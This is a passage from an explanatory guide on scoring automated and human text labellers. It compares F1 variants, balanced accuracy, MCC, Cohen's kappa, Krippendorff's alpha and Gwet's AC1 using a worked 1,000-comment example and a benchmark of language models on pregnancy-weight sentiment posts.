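A random sample of 50 comments has about a one-in-five chance of containing no safety comments (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Recall for "safety" is then undefined, and macro-F1 depends on how the empty class is handled. Opitz and Burst set its F1 to 0, so a model that labelled all 50 comments correctly would have a macro-F1 of (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67. A program that skipped the class would report 1.00. Skipping can make the score unstable, although it seems fairer, because a single false "safety" label can bring the class back with an F1 of 0 and cut the score by a third. Under either rule, a sample with no safety comments can't measure performance on "safety".

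An answer outside the codebook can also lower macro-F1 by adding a class. If the model answers "health" for just one of the 1,000 comments, some scoring programs will treat "health" as a fourth class with an F1 of 0, which would lower macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.50.

When a text can have several labels, the model makes a yes-or-no decision for each category, and micro-F1 no longer equals accuracy. A model that finds the cost complaint in a comment but misses the safety complaint makes one false negative and no false positive. "No concern" is also no longer a class, since it means that every answer was no.

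Leaving the easy class out of the average changes the scores for the same 1,000 comments, even though the labels are the same. "Cost" and "safety" together have 52 true positives, 34 false positives and 48 false negatives, so micro-F1 is 104 / (104 + 34 + 48) = 0.56. Macro-F1 is (0.61 + 0.44) / 2 = 0.53. Accuracy over the 2,000 yes-or-no decisions is 0.959, but answering no every time would score 0.950. That baseline would usually be higher still with a dozen categories, most of which don't apply to any given comment.

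Micro-F1 favours frequent labels, which is why *Mitigating bias in multilabel medical text classification* calls it particularly suitable for imbalanced labels and why Binkhonain and Alfayaz consider it misleading. The medical paper's advice works only if the rare labels don't matter much, and the paper itself reports macro-F1 alongside micro-F1.

### The same labeller on a different mix of texts

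Precision falls as a class becomes rarer, and F1 falls with it. If the model keeps its recall of 0.40 and specificity of 0.988 for "safety", its F1 is 0.57 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.44 at 3% and 0.15 at 0.3%. The model labels each kind of comment just as well as before, but as safety comments become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the comments it labels "safety".

As the number of irrelevant texts grows, a labeller would have to wrongly include a smaller share of them to keep its F1 steady. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* gives an example with 20 relevant texts, a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6. The labeller can maintain that precision while wrongly including 40% of the irrelevant texts if there are 30 of them, but only 9% if there are 130.

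F1 scores from collections with different class mixes are therefore not comparable. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, argues that a change in prevalence changes how much each type of error counts, so F1 scores at different prevalences are in effect different measures. Macro-F1 has the same problem because it averages F1 scores. For example, the fine-tuned model that scored 0.62 on Lee and colleagues' balanced set would probably score differently on a random sample from Reddit.

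Recall carries over better. Opitz points out that it can be used to estimate precision in a new collection:

precision = recall × prevalence / share of texts the model puts in the class

If 0.3% of the new comments are about safety and the model labels 1.35% of them "safety", its precision is about 0.40 × 0.003 / 0.0135 = 0.09. This calculation assumes the new safety comments are as easy to recognise as the old ones. It also requires an estimate of prevalence, which may be what the team wants to find out.

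### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the classes' recalls, and some papers call it macro-recall. Because it leaves out precision, it does not depend on how common each class is. With two classes, it is (sensitivity + specificity) / 2. For the 1,000 comments, it is (0.97 + 0.57 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.65.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the human labels and the model's. With two classes, where TN is the number of true negatives, the formula is:

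MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 to 1 and is closely related to Cohen's kappa. It is 0.43 for "safety" against everything else, and a multiclass version gives 0.55 for the whole confusion matrix. If a labeller always gives the same answer, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, use a limit argument to set the value to 0 in that case.

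Opitz compared these measures on five desirable properties: a mistake never raises the score, the score depends on which class a mistake involves, the score is an average over classes, it does not change with prevalence, and guessing has a known maximum score. Balanced accuracy has all five. Macro-F1 has four, but it changes with prevalence. The table shows two of these properties alongside the scores for the 1,000 comments.

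| Measure | Model | Always "no concern" | Changes with prevalence? | Can a mistake raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro-F1) | 0.922 | 0.900 | Yes | No |
| Weighted F1 | 0.919 | 0.853 | Yes | Yes |
| Macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.316 | Yes | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.646 | 0.333 | No | No |
| MCC | 0.549 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The problem in the last column is less serious than it sounds because, by Opitz's formula, an extra mistake can raise weighted F1 only when the score is below 0.5, which would be a poor result anyway.

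A more serious weakness of balanced accuracy is that it can be high when almost every positive label is wrong. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) describe a classifier that finds 100 of 101 positive cases and correctly rejects 95% of 99,900 negative ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.97, but it raises 5,000 false alarms, so only 2% of the cases it flags are real, and its MCC is 0.14. They show that a high MCC requires sensitivity, specificity, precision and the reliability of negative labels all to be high, while high balanced accuracy guarantees only three of the four.

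On the other hand, MCC can rank labellers wrongly if they were tested on different data. In another example from Chicco and colleagues, classifier A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7, and classifier B has 0.8 for both. A has an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced dataset, and B has 0.3 on one where only 5% of cases are positive. B would score higher on either dataset if both were tested on it.

When a class is rare, choosing a labeller by F1 or MCC also tends to favour one that applies that label sparingly. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, simulated two overlapping groups and looked for the cut-off that gave the highest MCC. That cut-off correctly identified 77% of the smaller group when it made up 30% of the data, but only 32% when it made up 1%. Variants of the F-score behaved similarly. The same could happen to a team that tries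 several prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Holzmann and Klar regard this as a defect and propose modified measures. With one of them, the best cut-off at 1% found 70% of the small group, but I estimate from their figures that only about one in 11 of the cases it flagged would be real, compared with about one in three under the ordinary MCC. Whether the modified measure is an improvement depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm.

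### Which mistakes cost more

Each of these scores assumes how serious each kind of mistake is, though researchers seldom choose that assumption deliberately. Ferrer shows that accuracy and balanced accuracy are special cases of expected cost, the average penalty for a labeller's decisions. Accuracy weights every mistake equally. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) notes that in criminal sentencing this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

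Balanced accuracy gives more weight to mistakes on rarer classes, in inverse proportion to class size. In the 1,000 comments, missing one safety comment lowers the score as much as mislabelling 30 "no concern" comments, because there are 30 times as many "no concern" comments. If safety comments became ten times rarer, the ratio would rise to about 300, even though missing one would do no more harm than before.

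The choice of metric can change which labeller scores higher. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested two automated judges that label whether chatbot responses break a rule, using 1,000 responses of which 83 did. Judge A found 63 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B found 47 and raised 69 false alarms. Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75.

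Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because they want to compare how often different chatbots break the rule. The difference a judge measures between two chatbots is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so A suits their purpose. A team that has to read every flagged response might choose differently. A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for that team only if finding one more violation is worth reading four more harmless responses.

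They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked the chatbots in 75% of cases, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for accuracy. The simulated judges' sensitivities and false-alarm rates were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so many of the judges were worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy's advantage might be larger or smaller among the fairly good judges that people choose between in practice.

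A team that can roughly estimate the cost of each kind of mistake can skip this debate. It adds up the cost of the model's mistakes and, as Ferrer recommends, divides by the same total for the best labeller that always gives the same answer. A result above 1 means the model is worse than giving every text that one label. If all mistakes cost the same, the model's 78 mistakes are divided by the 100 made by always answering "no concern", which gives 0.78. If a missed safety comment costs 20 times as much as any other mistake, the ratio falls to 420 / 670 = 0.63.

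Suppose instead that a "safety" label automatically suspends the user's account, and that a false one does 10 times as much harm as any other mistake. If each other mistake counts as 1, the model's 12 false "safety" labels add up to 120 and its other 66 mistakes to 66. The total is 186, against 100 for always answering "no concern", a ratio of 1.86. The company would do better without the model, even though its macro-F1 is still 0.67.

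### What to report

Labellers with the same macro-F1 can have quite different recall on individual classes. Opitz re-examined a 2017 SemEval contest in classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two joint winners and the fifth-placed system both had a macro-F1 of 0.660. The winner's recall was 0.88 for one class but only 0.51 for another, while the fifth-placed system's recall was between 0.64 and 0.70 for every class. A company that doesn't know what mix of opinions to expect might well prefer the fifth-placed system.

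An average can also look respectable when one class does badly. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a three-class example with a macro-F1 of 0.757, in which the labeller misses half of one class. The simplest remedy is to publish the confusion matrix as counts, because readers can calculate every score in this section from it. Next to it belongs a table like this one for the 1,000 comments, with 95% intervals in brackets:

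| Class | Texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concern | 900 | 0.95 (0.94–0.96) | 0.97 (0.95–0.98) | 0.96 |
| Cost | 70 | 0.65 (0.52–0.75) | 0.57 (0.45–0.68) | 0.61 |
| Safety | 30 | 0.50 (0.31–0.69) | 0.40 (0.25–0.58) | 0.44 |

For a paper with room for only a few summary numbers, Opitz suggests reporting accuracy with macro-recall, because accuracy describes performance on the collection at hand and macro-recall depends less on its mix of classes. Macro-F1 is a useful addition because it also reflects precision. For any score it reports, a paper should state the formula, the majority-class baseline's score, which classes are in the average, and how it handled empty classes and invalid answers. It should also say how the researchers selected the test texts.

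The intervals in the table assume the comments are independent. If 20 of the 30 safety comments came from one thread about the same incident, the model would probably get most of them right or most of them wrong, and the true uncertainty would be larger. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) covers scoring on clustered data like this. A team working with forum posts or chat logs should at least count how many threads or users its rare cases come from.

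## What do agreement statistics say, and what do they leave out?

Many studies report an agreement coefficient instead of F1, especially when they compare coders with one another. These coefficients start from raw agreement, the share of texts to which two labellers give the same label, and correct it for agreement expected by chance. In the 1,000 invented comments, raw agreement between the human coders and the model is 0.922. For the same labels, Cohen's kappa, the most widely used coefficient, is 0.547, and Gwet's AC1, a newer one, is 0.915, only because they estimate chance agreement differently. A reader might reject the model after seeing only the kappa, or stop checking it after seeing only the AC1.

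### What "chance" means in each coefficient

Raw agreement is hard to compare across studies because the agreement expected by chance varies. Two people who pick labels at random agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is also higher when one category is very common. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives the example of a collection in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two coders who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of the utterances (0.95² + 0.05²), so real coders who agreed on 90% would be doing slightly worse than chance.

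Most coefficients correct for this with the same formula, where Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

A chance-corrected agreement statistic is the labellers' agreement above chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 1 when the labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

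The simplest assumption is that chance picks every category equally often. With three categories, Ae is 1/3, and the resulting coefficient, called S, is 0.883. Its weakness is that unused categories raise it. Adding two labels that nobody chose would raise S to 0.90. Gwet, the statistician who devised AC1, considers this objection unfounded, arguing in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* that padding a scheme with dummy categories is malpractice and that using a different statistic would not fix it.

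Cohen's kappa instead calculates chance agreement as if each labeller kept its own mix of labels but assigned them without regard to the text. The human coders labelled 90% of the comments "no concern" and the model labelled 91.4% that way, so both would choose that label by chance for 0.900 × 0.914 = 0.823 of the comments. Adding 0.070 × 0.062 for "cost" and 0.030 × 0.024 for "safety" brings chance agreement (Ae) to 0.828. With observed agreement of 0.922, kappa is (0.922 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.547.

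Scott's pi assumes that both labellers use the categories in the same proportions, which it estimates by averaging their observed proportions. The averages here are 90.7%, 6.6% and 2.7%. The sum of their squares is again 0.828, so pi is also 0.547.

Kappa and pi differ when one labeller uses a category much more than the other. Suppose two labellers sort 100 comments into complaints and other comments, and agree on 70. If each marks 50 as complaints, both coefficients are 0.40. If one marks 35 and the other 65, pi is still 0.40 but kappa rises to 0.45, because labellers with such different rates would agree less often by chance. Some researchers think this rewards labellers for disagreeing about how common complaints are. Artstein and Poesio find it less paradoxical than it sounds. In their account, kappa estimates chance agreement between the two labellers who did the work, while pi estimates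 it between arbitrary labellers, and a researcher should choose according to which of these matters.

With three or more labellers, some may agree on a text while others don't, so Fleiss' kappa counts agreeing pairs. If two of three coders label a comment "safety" and the third labels it "cost", one of the three pairs agrees and the comment scores 1/3. Observed agreement (Ao) is the average of these scores, and expected agreement (Ae) is calculated from all the coders' labels pooled together, as in Scott's pi. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa therefore extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, and Artstein and Poesio point out that papers often confuse the two.

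Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the share of label pairs on the same text that differ, here 0.078. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if the pairs came from all the labels regardless of text, here 0.172. These give an alpha of 0.547. When every disagreement counts equally, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size, which here changes alpha in the fourth decimal place.

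Researchers often prefer alpha because it allows missing labels and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Suppose 30% of sentiment labels are positive, 40% neutral and 30% negative, and two labellers disagree on 10 of 100 comments. If all disagreements count the same, alpha is 0.85. If the researchers place the labels on a scale of −1, 0 and 1 and square the distances, a disagreement between positive and negative counts four times as much as one between positive and neutral. Alpha is then 0.92 if all ten disagreements involve "neutral" and 0.67 if all ten are between positive and negative. When texts can have several labels, researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between two sets of labels. Different choices produce different alphas from the same data, which makes the values hard to interpret.

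Gwet's AC1 assumes that coders label easy texts for a reason and guess only on hard ones, so only guesses can produce agreement by chance. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet calculates chance agreement by multiplying the propensity to guess by the probability that a guess leads to agreement, which is 1/3 with three categories.

Nobody can see which labels were guesses. Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels are spread over the categories: it is 1 when all categories are equally common and approaches 0 as one takes over. With *q* categories and an average share π for each, the formula is:

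share of guesses = Σ π(1 − π) / (1 − 1/*q*)

For the 1,000 comments, this gives 0.172 / 0.667 = 0.258. Multiplying by 1/3 gives a chance agreement of 0.086, compared with a chance agreement of 0.828 for kappa. AC1 is therefore (0.922 − 0.086) / (1 − 0.086) = 0.915.

The next table adds two labellers whose labels do not depend on the comment's text. One uses the model's labels shuffled at random among the comments, and the other is the program that labels everything "no concern".

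| Measure | Chance agreement, model | Model | Model's labels shuffled | Always "no concern" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none | 0.922 | 0.828 | 0.900 |
| S | 0.333 | 0.883 | 0.741 | 0.850 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.828 | 0.547 | 0 | 0 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | 0.828 | 0.547 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.828 | 0.547 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.086 | 0.915 | 0.811 | 0.895 |

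If the three classes were equally common and raw agreement were still 0.922, every coefficient in the table would be 0.883. As "no concern" becomes more common, kappa, pi and alpha fall while AC1 rises.

### High agreement with a low kappa

When one class dominates, two labellers can agree on nearly every item and still have a low kappa. Feinstein and Cicchetti drew attention to this in 1990, and researchers have since called it the kappa paradox.

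Nakamura and colleagues compared models with human coders on tasks from 14 political science studies. For each task, three doctoral students separately decided whether each of 100 texts expressed a particular concept. In four tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The coders agreed on more than 85% of texts in each of these tasks, but alpha was below 0.45. The table shows those four tasks, followed by two with more even classes.

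| Concept | Average agreement between two coders | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Climate security | 87.3% | 0.431 |
| Western dysfunction | 88.7% | 0.392 |
| Fund allocation | 85.3% | 0.382 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.372 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.734 |
| Gun control | 72.0% | 0.411 |

The coders agreed about equally often on fiscal policy and Western dysfunction, but the alpha for one is nearly twice the alpha for the other. Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks into higher and lower reliability groups at an alpha of 0.4. Gun control went into the higher group with 72% agreement, while commercial issues went into the lower group despite 90% agreement. The researchers attribute the low alphas partly to uneven classes and partly to having given the coders no training or practice round.

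The alpha of 0.372 reflects real disagreement about which texts raise commercial issues, despite the 90% agreement. That 90% means the three coders were unanimous on 85 texts and split on 15. The alpha implies that only about 9% of all their labels were positive, so they can have unanimously found commercial issues in no more than three or four texts. When one coder found commercial issues in a text, a second coder did so only about 42% of the time. For gun control, the same figure for the rarer label is about 64%. Alpha therefore ranks the two tasks correctly if the aim is to identify the texts with the rarer label.

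Nakamura and colleagues warn that changing one label can shift alpha dramatically when a class is rare and there are only 100 texts. In the commercial issues task, alpha would have risen by about 0.06 if one coder had changed a single label to make a two-to-one split unanimously positive.

*Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young*, which tests a checklist for describing personal stories, reports an extreme case. On an item about visual difficulties, average agreement between repeated codings was 98.8% and kappa was 0.00. Kappa is exactly 0 whenever a rare label appears in one set of labels and never in the other, however many other texts match. The sample had too few such stories to test whether the coders could recognise one, so the result doesn't show that they were careless.

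### The dispute over the paradox

Critics of kappa object to how it corrects for chance agreement. The correction assumes that two labellers' labels are independent on every text, but labels from people who read the same texts are rarely independent. Gwet argues that independence makes sense only for the hard texts, where coders guess, and that kappa therefore subtracts too much. In one of Gwet's examples, two clinicians classified the back pain of 100 patients and agreed on 65. Kappa was 0.32, and Gwet's alternative, AC1, was 0.53.

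Zhao (2011) argues in *When to use Scott’s π or Krippendorff's α, if ever?* that the chance model behind pi and alpha, taken literally, describes coders whose first priority is to fill a fixed quota for each category and whose second is to code as much as possible by chance. Coders rarely work this way, so Zhao concludes that researchers should rarely use either coefficient.

In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgements were right and could estimate how much agreement came from guessing. They grouped the answers into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings, varying the difficulty, the number of categories and how uneven the categories were. They defined true reliability as the agreement left after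 removing what came from guessing, and tested how well each reliability coefficient predicted it.

Raw agreement was the best predictor of true reliability, accounting for 84% of its variation between sessions, although it was 13 percentage points too high on average. AC1 accounted for 72%. Pi, kappa and alpha each accounted for only 31% and were more than 31 points too low. Uneven category frequencies had no effect on true reliability in the experiment, but they lowered pi, kappa and alpha.

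These results are a good reason not to rank datasets by kappa when their class mixes differ. They are weaker evidence that kappa measures the wrong thing, because that conclusion largely follows from how true reliability was defined. The definition counts every correct agreement equally, so 99 agreements on a common category can outweigh a failure on the one rare item. Kappa was designed to be sensitive to such failures. A 99-to-1 split also leaves only about one pair in the rarer category in a session of 100, which is too little data for any coefficient to be stable.

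Defenders of kappa reply that agreement is less impressive when one class dominates. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, imagine two raters who each rate 90% of cases positive. If they never rate the same case negative, they agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible with those totals. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke show that this happens because, with two categories, the "chance agreement" AC1 subtracts equals the *disagreement* expected between independent raters. They regard pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 as "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules", though they leave open whether AC1 could have some separate use.

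Gwet's method of estimating guesses is also doubtful for user comments. A coder or model that defaults to "no concern" when a comment is unclear makes the labels more uneven, which lowers AC1's estimate of how much that coder or model is guessing.

*Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) shows that pi and kappa can also be read as intraclass correlations, an interpretation that doesn't depend on anybody guessing. Roughly, these measure how much of the variation in the labels comes from differences between texts rather than between labellers. If nearly every text has the same label, the variation between texts is small, and a few disagreements can outweigh it. On this reading, raw agreement estimates how often two labellers will match on the next text, while kappa estimates how well their labels tell texts apart, which is what a team needs to know if it wants to find rare safety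 complaints.

The paradox is also much less puzzling when kappa is calculated for one rare class against everything else. For "safety" in the 1,000 comments, raw agreement is 0.970, kappa is 0.43 and F1 is 0.44. Kappa gets closer to F1 as the number of comments that both labellers leave out of the class grows. A low kappa for a rare class therefore usually means, like a low F1, that the two labellers often disagree about which texts belong in it.

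F1 is also a measure of agreement. If one labeller is picked at random and has put a comment in the class, F1 is the probability that the other labeller has too. Researchers call this positive specific agreement, and some clinical critics of kappa recommend reporting it with its negative counterpart. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) describes this proposal and another called PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for uneven classes and for labellers' differing habits. With two categories, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so for "safety" it is 0.94. Specific agreement is more useful here because it shows the weak result for "safety" (0.44) separately from the strong result for everything else (0.98), while PABAK combines them into one number.

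### Where the cut-offs come from

Readers usually want to know whether a kappa is good. The most popular answer is a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | poor |
| up to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch offered the scale as a guideline and acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary.

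The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 come from content analysis, the systematic coding of media and documents. In a 1980 textbook, Krippendorff described how an earlier research team relied on variables with a reliability above 0.80 and drew only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. Later researchers turned this into a general rule, but often applied the lower cut-off without treating the conclusions as tentative.

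Neither set of cut-offs is based on how much harm errors do. The same cut-off also corresponds to different rates of disagreement depending on how common each class is. With two equally common classes, a kappa of 0.80 means that labellers disagree on 10% of texts. If one class makes up only 3% of texts, it means they disagree on 1.2%. Despite this lower overall rate, when one labeller puts a text in the rare class, the other does so only about 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the balanced classes. Artstein and Poesio set a more sensible standard, that the level of agreement required should depend on the purposes of the study. A researcher estimating broad trends can tolerate disagreements that would be unacceptable if each label led to a decision about a person.

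Chance alone can move a result from one band to another. The 95% confidence interval for the model's kappa of 0.547 runs from about 0.46 to 0.63, so its true agreement with the coders could be either "moderate" or "substantial".

The choice of coefficient can also change how strong agreement appears. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* compared two raters with a senior colleague on 1,170 decisions about whether a patient had good reason to have a catheter. The two raters matched the senior colleague on 91.2% and 94.0% of decisions. Their kappas, 0.630 and 0.707, fall in the "substantial" band, while their AC1s, 0.885 and 0.925, fall in the "almost perfect" band.

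*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, likewise reports agreement between one pair of raters that is "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). Vach and Gerke argue against applying the Landis and Koch scale to AC1, because Landis and Koch wrote it for kappa and AC1 is usually higher. The 1,000 comments support their argument, because even after random shuffling the model's labels have an AC1 of 0.811, which is "almost perfect" on that scale.

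### Agreement without accuracy

A coding procedure is reliable if it gives consistent results when different people apply it, and valid if those results capture what the researchers set out to measure. Krippendorff explains in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely and leave researchers unsure what they are analysing. But reliable results can still be invalid because, as Artstein and Poesio put it, two observers of an event "may well share the same prejudice" and both be wrong.

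A high kappa between two models, or between two prompts for the same model, is poor evidence of accuracy because both can make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 comments are negative, 30 of them are sarcastic, and two models take the sarcasm literally and label those 30 "positive". Their agreement on these comments raises their kappa, even though both have mislabelled 30% of the negative comments. Agreement with a careful human coder is better evidence because people and models are less likely to make identical mistakes, though they can still share some.

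Researchers can increase reliability in ways that reduce validity. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of replacing a judgement about a text with a keyword count. Anyone can replicate the count exactly, but it may no longer measure the concept. They also warn against rules that assign every unclear text to the negative category. Coders might agree more often on "safety" if they labelled every vague report of harm "no concern", but they would then undercount safety concerns more consistently.

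Krippendorff and some critics of alpha disagree about whether a reliability coefficient is supposed to measure the degree of agreement. *Do not force agreement* (2016) argues against Krippendorff that it is, and replies that he once treated reliability and agreement as synonyms. A reader of a paper about automated labels is safer assuming only that the coefficient describes how consistently two or more labellers used a set of categories on a particular sample.

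A single kappa doesn't show whether the errors are mostly false positives or false negatives, even when one of the labellers is a trustworthy gold standard. Suppose that 100 comments in a different set of 1,000 are truly about safety, and three models label the full set as follows.

| Model | Safety comments missed | False alarms | Kappa | Share labelled "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0.67 | 10.0% |
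| B | 0 | 82 | 0.67 | 18.2% |
| C | 47 | 0 | 0.67 | 5.3% |

All three models have a kappa at the conventional cut-off. Model A mislabels 60 comments, but its mistakes cancel out, so its percentage is right. Model B nearly doubles the true share, and Model C nearly halves it. Comparing the two labellers' totals for each category would show B's overcount and C's undercount, and takes no more data than calculating kappa.

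In the catheter audit, the rater with the higher kappa endorsed 75% of the decisions that the senior rater had endorsed, while the rater with the lower kappa endorsed 82%. If missing a justified catheter matters more than approving an unjustified one, the rater with the lower kappa is the better match.

### Kappa as a score for a classifier

Some researchers use kappa to score a classifier against correct labels. The review *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* recommends it for uneven classes, where accuracy can mislead. Kappa solves that problem because a labeller that always gives the same answer scores 0.

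Delgado and Tibau argue that researchers should avoid using kappa to evaluate classifiers because it can give a worse classifier a higher score. In one of their examples, a two-class classifier has one true positive, one true negative and one false positive. As the number of false negatives grows from 4 to 100, kappa rises from −0.21 to −0.02, while the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls from −0.30 to −0.49, as one would expect. The two scores are identical when the confusion matrix is symmetric, meaning that the classifier mistakes A for B as often as B for A. They differ most when nearly all the mistakes are of one kind.

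The two-class examples are less worrying than they look because every one of these kappas is below 0, so the classifier is already worse than chance. This is no coincidence. With two classes, the formula for kappa is:

kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FN)(FN + TN) + (TP + FP)(FP + TN)]

An additional miss or false alarm never raises kappa's numerator and always raises its denominator, so kappa must fall if it is positive. The problem therefore won't arise when choosing between reasonably good two-class labellers.

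With three or more classes, added mistakes can also raise a kappa that is already above 0. Suppose a model labels all 900 "no concern" comments correctly, finds 20 of the 70 cost comments, and labels the other 50 and all 30 safety comments "no concern". Its kappa is 0.31. If the sample gains ten more cost comments and the model labels them all "safety", kappa rises to 0.33, while MCC falls from 0.43 to 0.41. Kappa rises because the extra comments make the classes less uneven, which lowers chance agreement by more than the ten mistakes lower raw agreement.

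Opitz disagrees with Delgado and Tibau, who prefer MCC. A mistake can also raise MCC, and Opitz finds kappa slightly easier to interpret because its denominator is the gap between chance and a perfect score. MCC depends more than kappa on how unevenly a classifier uses its labels, and it favours uneven use whatever the true mix of classes.

Opitz also shows what remains of kappa once class sizes no longer matter. If every class is given equal weight, kappa becomes balanced accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0:

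adjusted kappa = (balanced accuracy − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of classes. For the 1,000 comments, the value is (0.646 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.47, a little below the ordinary kappa of 0.547. MCC doesn't simplify in this way.

A more basic reason to be careful with kappa is that it treats both labellers alike, so swapping the human and model labels leaves it unchanged. That suits a comparison between two coders when neither is assumed to be correct. When one set of labels is the gold standard, the swap turns every missed safety comment into a false alarm, a difference that precision and recall capture but kappa does not.

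## How closely do current models match human coders on sentiment?

People who write on Reddit about their weight in pregnancy often mix facts, worry and good news in one post, so the overall tone is hard to label. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions* (Rashid, White and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models on such posts. Two experts separately labelled 210 posts as positive, neutral or negative, and they chose the same label for 124 of them (59%, kappa 0.344). A third expert labelled the disputed posts, and the majority label became the reference. The researchers dropped ten posts on which all three experts differed, which left 104 neutral, 49 positive and 47 negative posts. They used 50 of these 200 posts to develop prompts and held out the other 150 for testing.

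The experts had little guidance beyond being asked to judge the writer's overall emotional tone. The study's records contain no tested codebook and no practice round. The experts split between neutral and negative on a post whose writer reported gaining a lot of weight, said the clinician was not worried and asked whether this was normal. They split between positive and negative on another post, whose writer celebrated a good glucose test and then expressed distress about weight.

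Google's Gemini-3-Flash had the highest weighted F1 on the test set, 0.662, with a kappa of 0.478. It matched the reference label on 98 of the 150 posts (65%), while a program that always answered "neutral" would have matched about half. The lowest-scoring of the ten models reached 0.593, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so the study doesn't show which model is best. The researchers chose the commercial models for their low cost, and stronger ones might do better.

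They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, the small model that did well on Lee and colleagues' misinformation comments. They trained it on 160 of the 200 posts and tested it on the other 40, repeating this five times so that every post was tested once. Its average weighted F1 was 0.708, up from 0.605 for the untuned version on the 150 test posts. The 0.708 comes from different test batches and lies within Gemini's confidence interval (0.587 to 0.729), so it doesn't show that RoBERTa is better. But it suggests that 160 labelled posts can bring a small, free model to about Gemini's level.

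Gemini made 29 of its 52 errors (55.8%) on posts that the two experts had labelled differently, somewhat more than those posts' 42% share of the test set. It mislabelled 46% of the disputed posts (29 of 63) and 26% of the posts on which the experts had independently agreed (23 of 87). Ambiguous posts were harder, but they can't account for all the errors.

### Why a model can match the consensus better than experts match each other

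On the 150 test posts, Gemini matched the consensus 65% of the time, and the two experts matched each other 58% of the time. Rashid and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that Gemini's kappa was 0.14 higher than the experts', which could easily be read as Gemini outperforming them. In the published paper, they left this comparison out of the abstract and warned that the figures measure different things.

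The reason is that majority labels contain fewer mistakes than one person's labels. Suppose three experts each label 80% of posts correctly, make their mistakes independently and choose the two wrong labels equally often. Any two of them will agree on 66% of posts (0.8² + 2 × 0.1²). When at least two of the three agree, their shared label is correct 94% of the time, because two correct experts outvote one who is wrong. A model that also labels 80% of posts correctly will match that majority label on 76% of posts. The model is only as accurate as each expert, but its score is ten points higher than the experts' agreement with each other. Even a model with 69% accuracy would match the majority as often as two experts match each other.

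Comparing each expert with the consensus has the opposite problem of favouring the experts, because their own votes helped to decide it. The two experts matched it on 76.5% and 82.5% of the 200 posts, well above Gemini. In the example, an expert who labels 80% of posts correctly would match the majority on 85%, nine points more than the equally accurate model.

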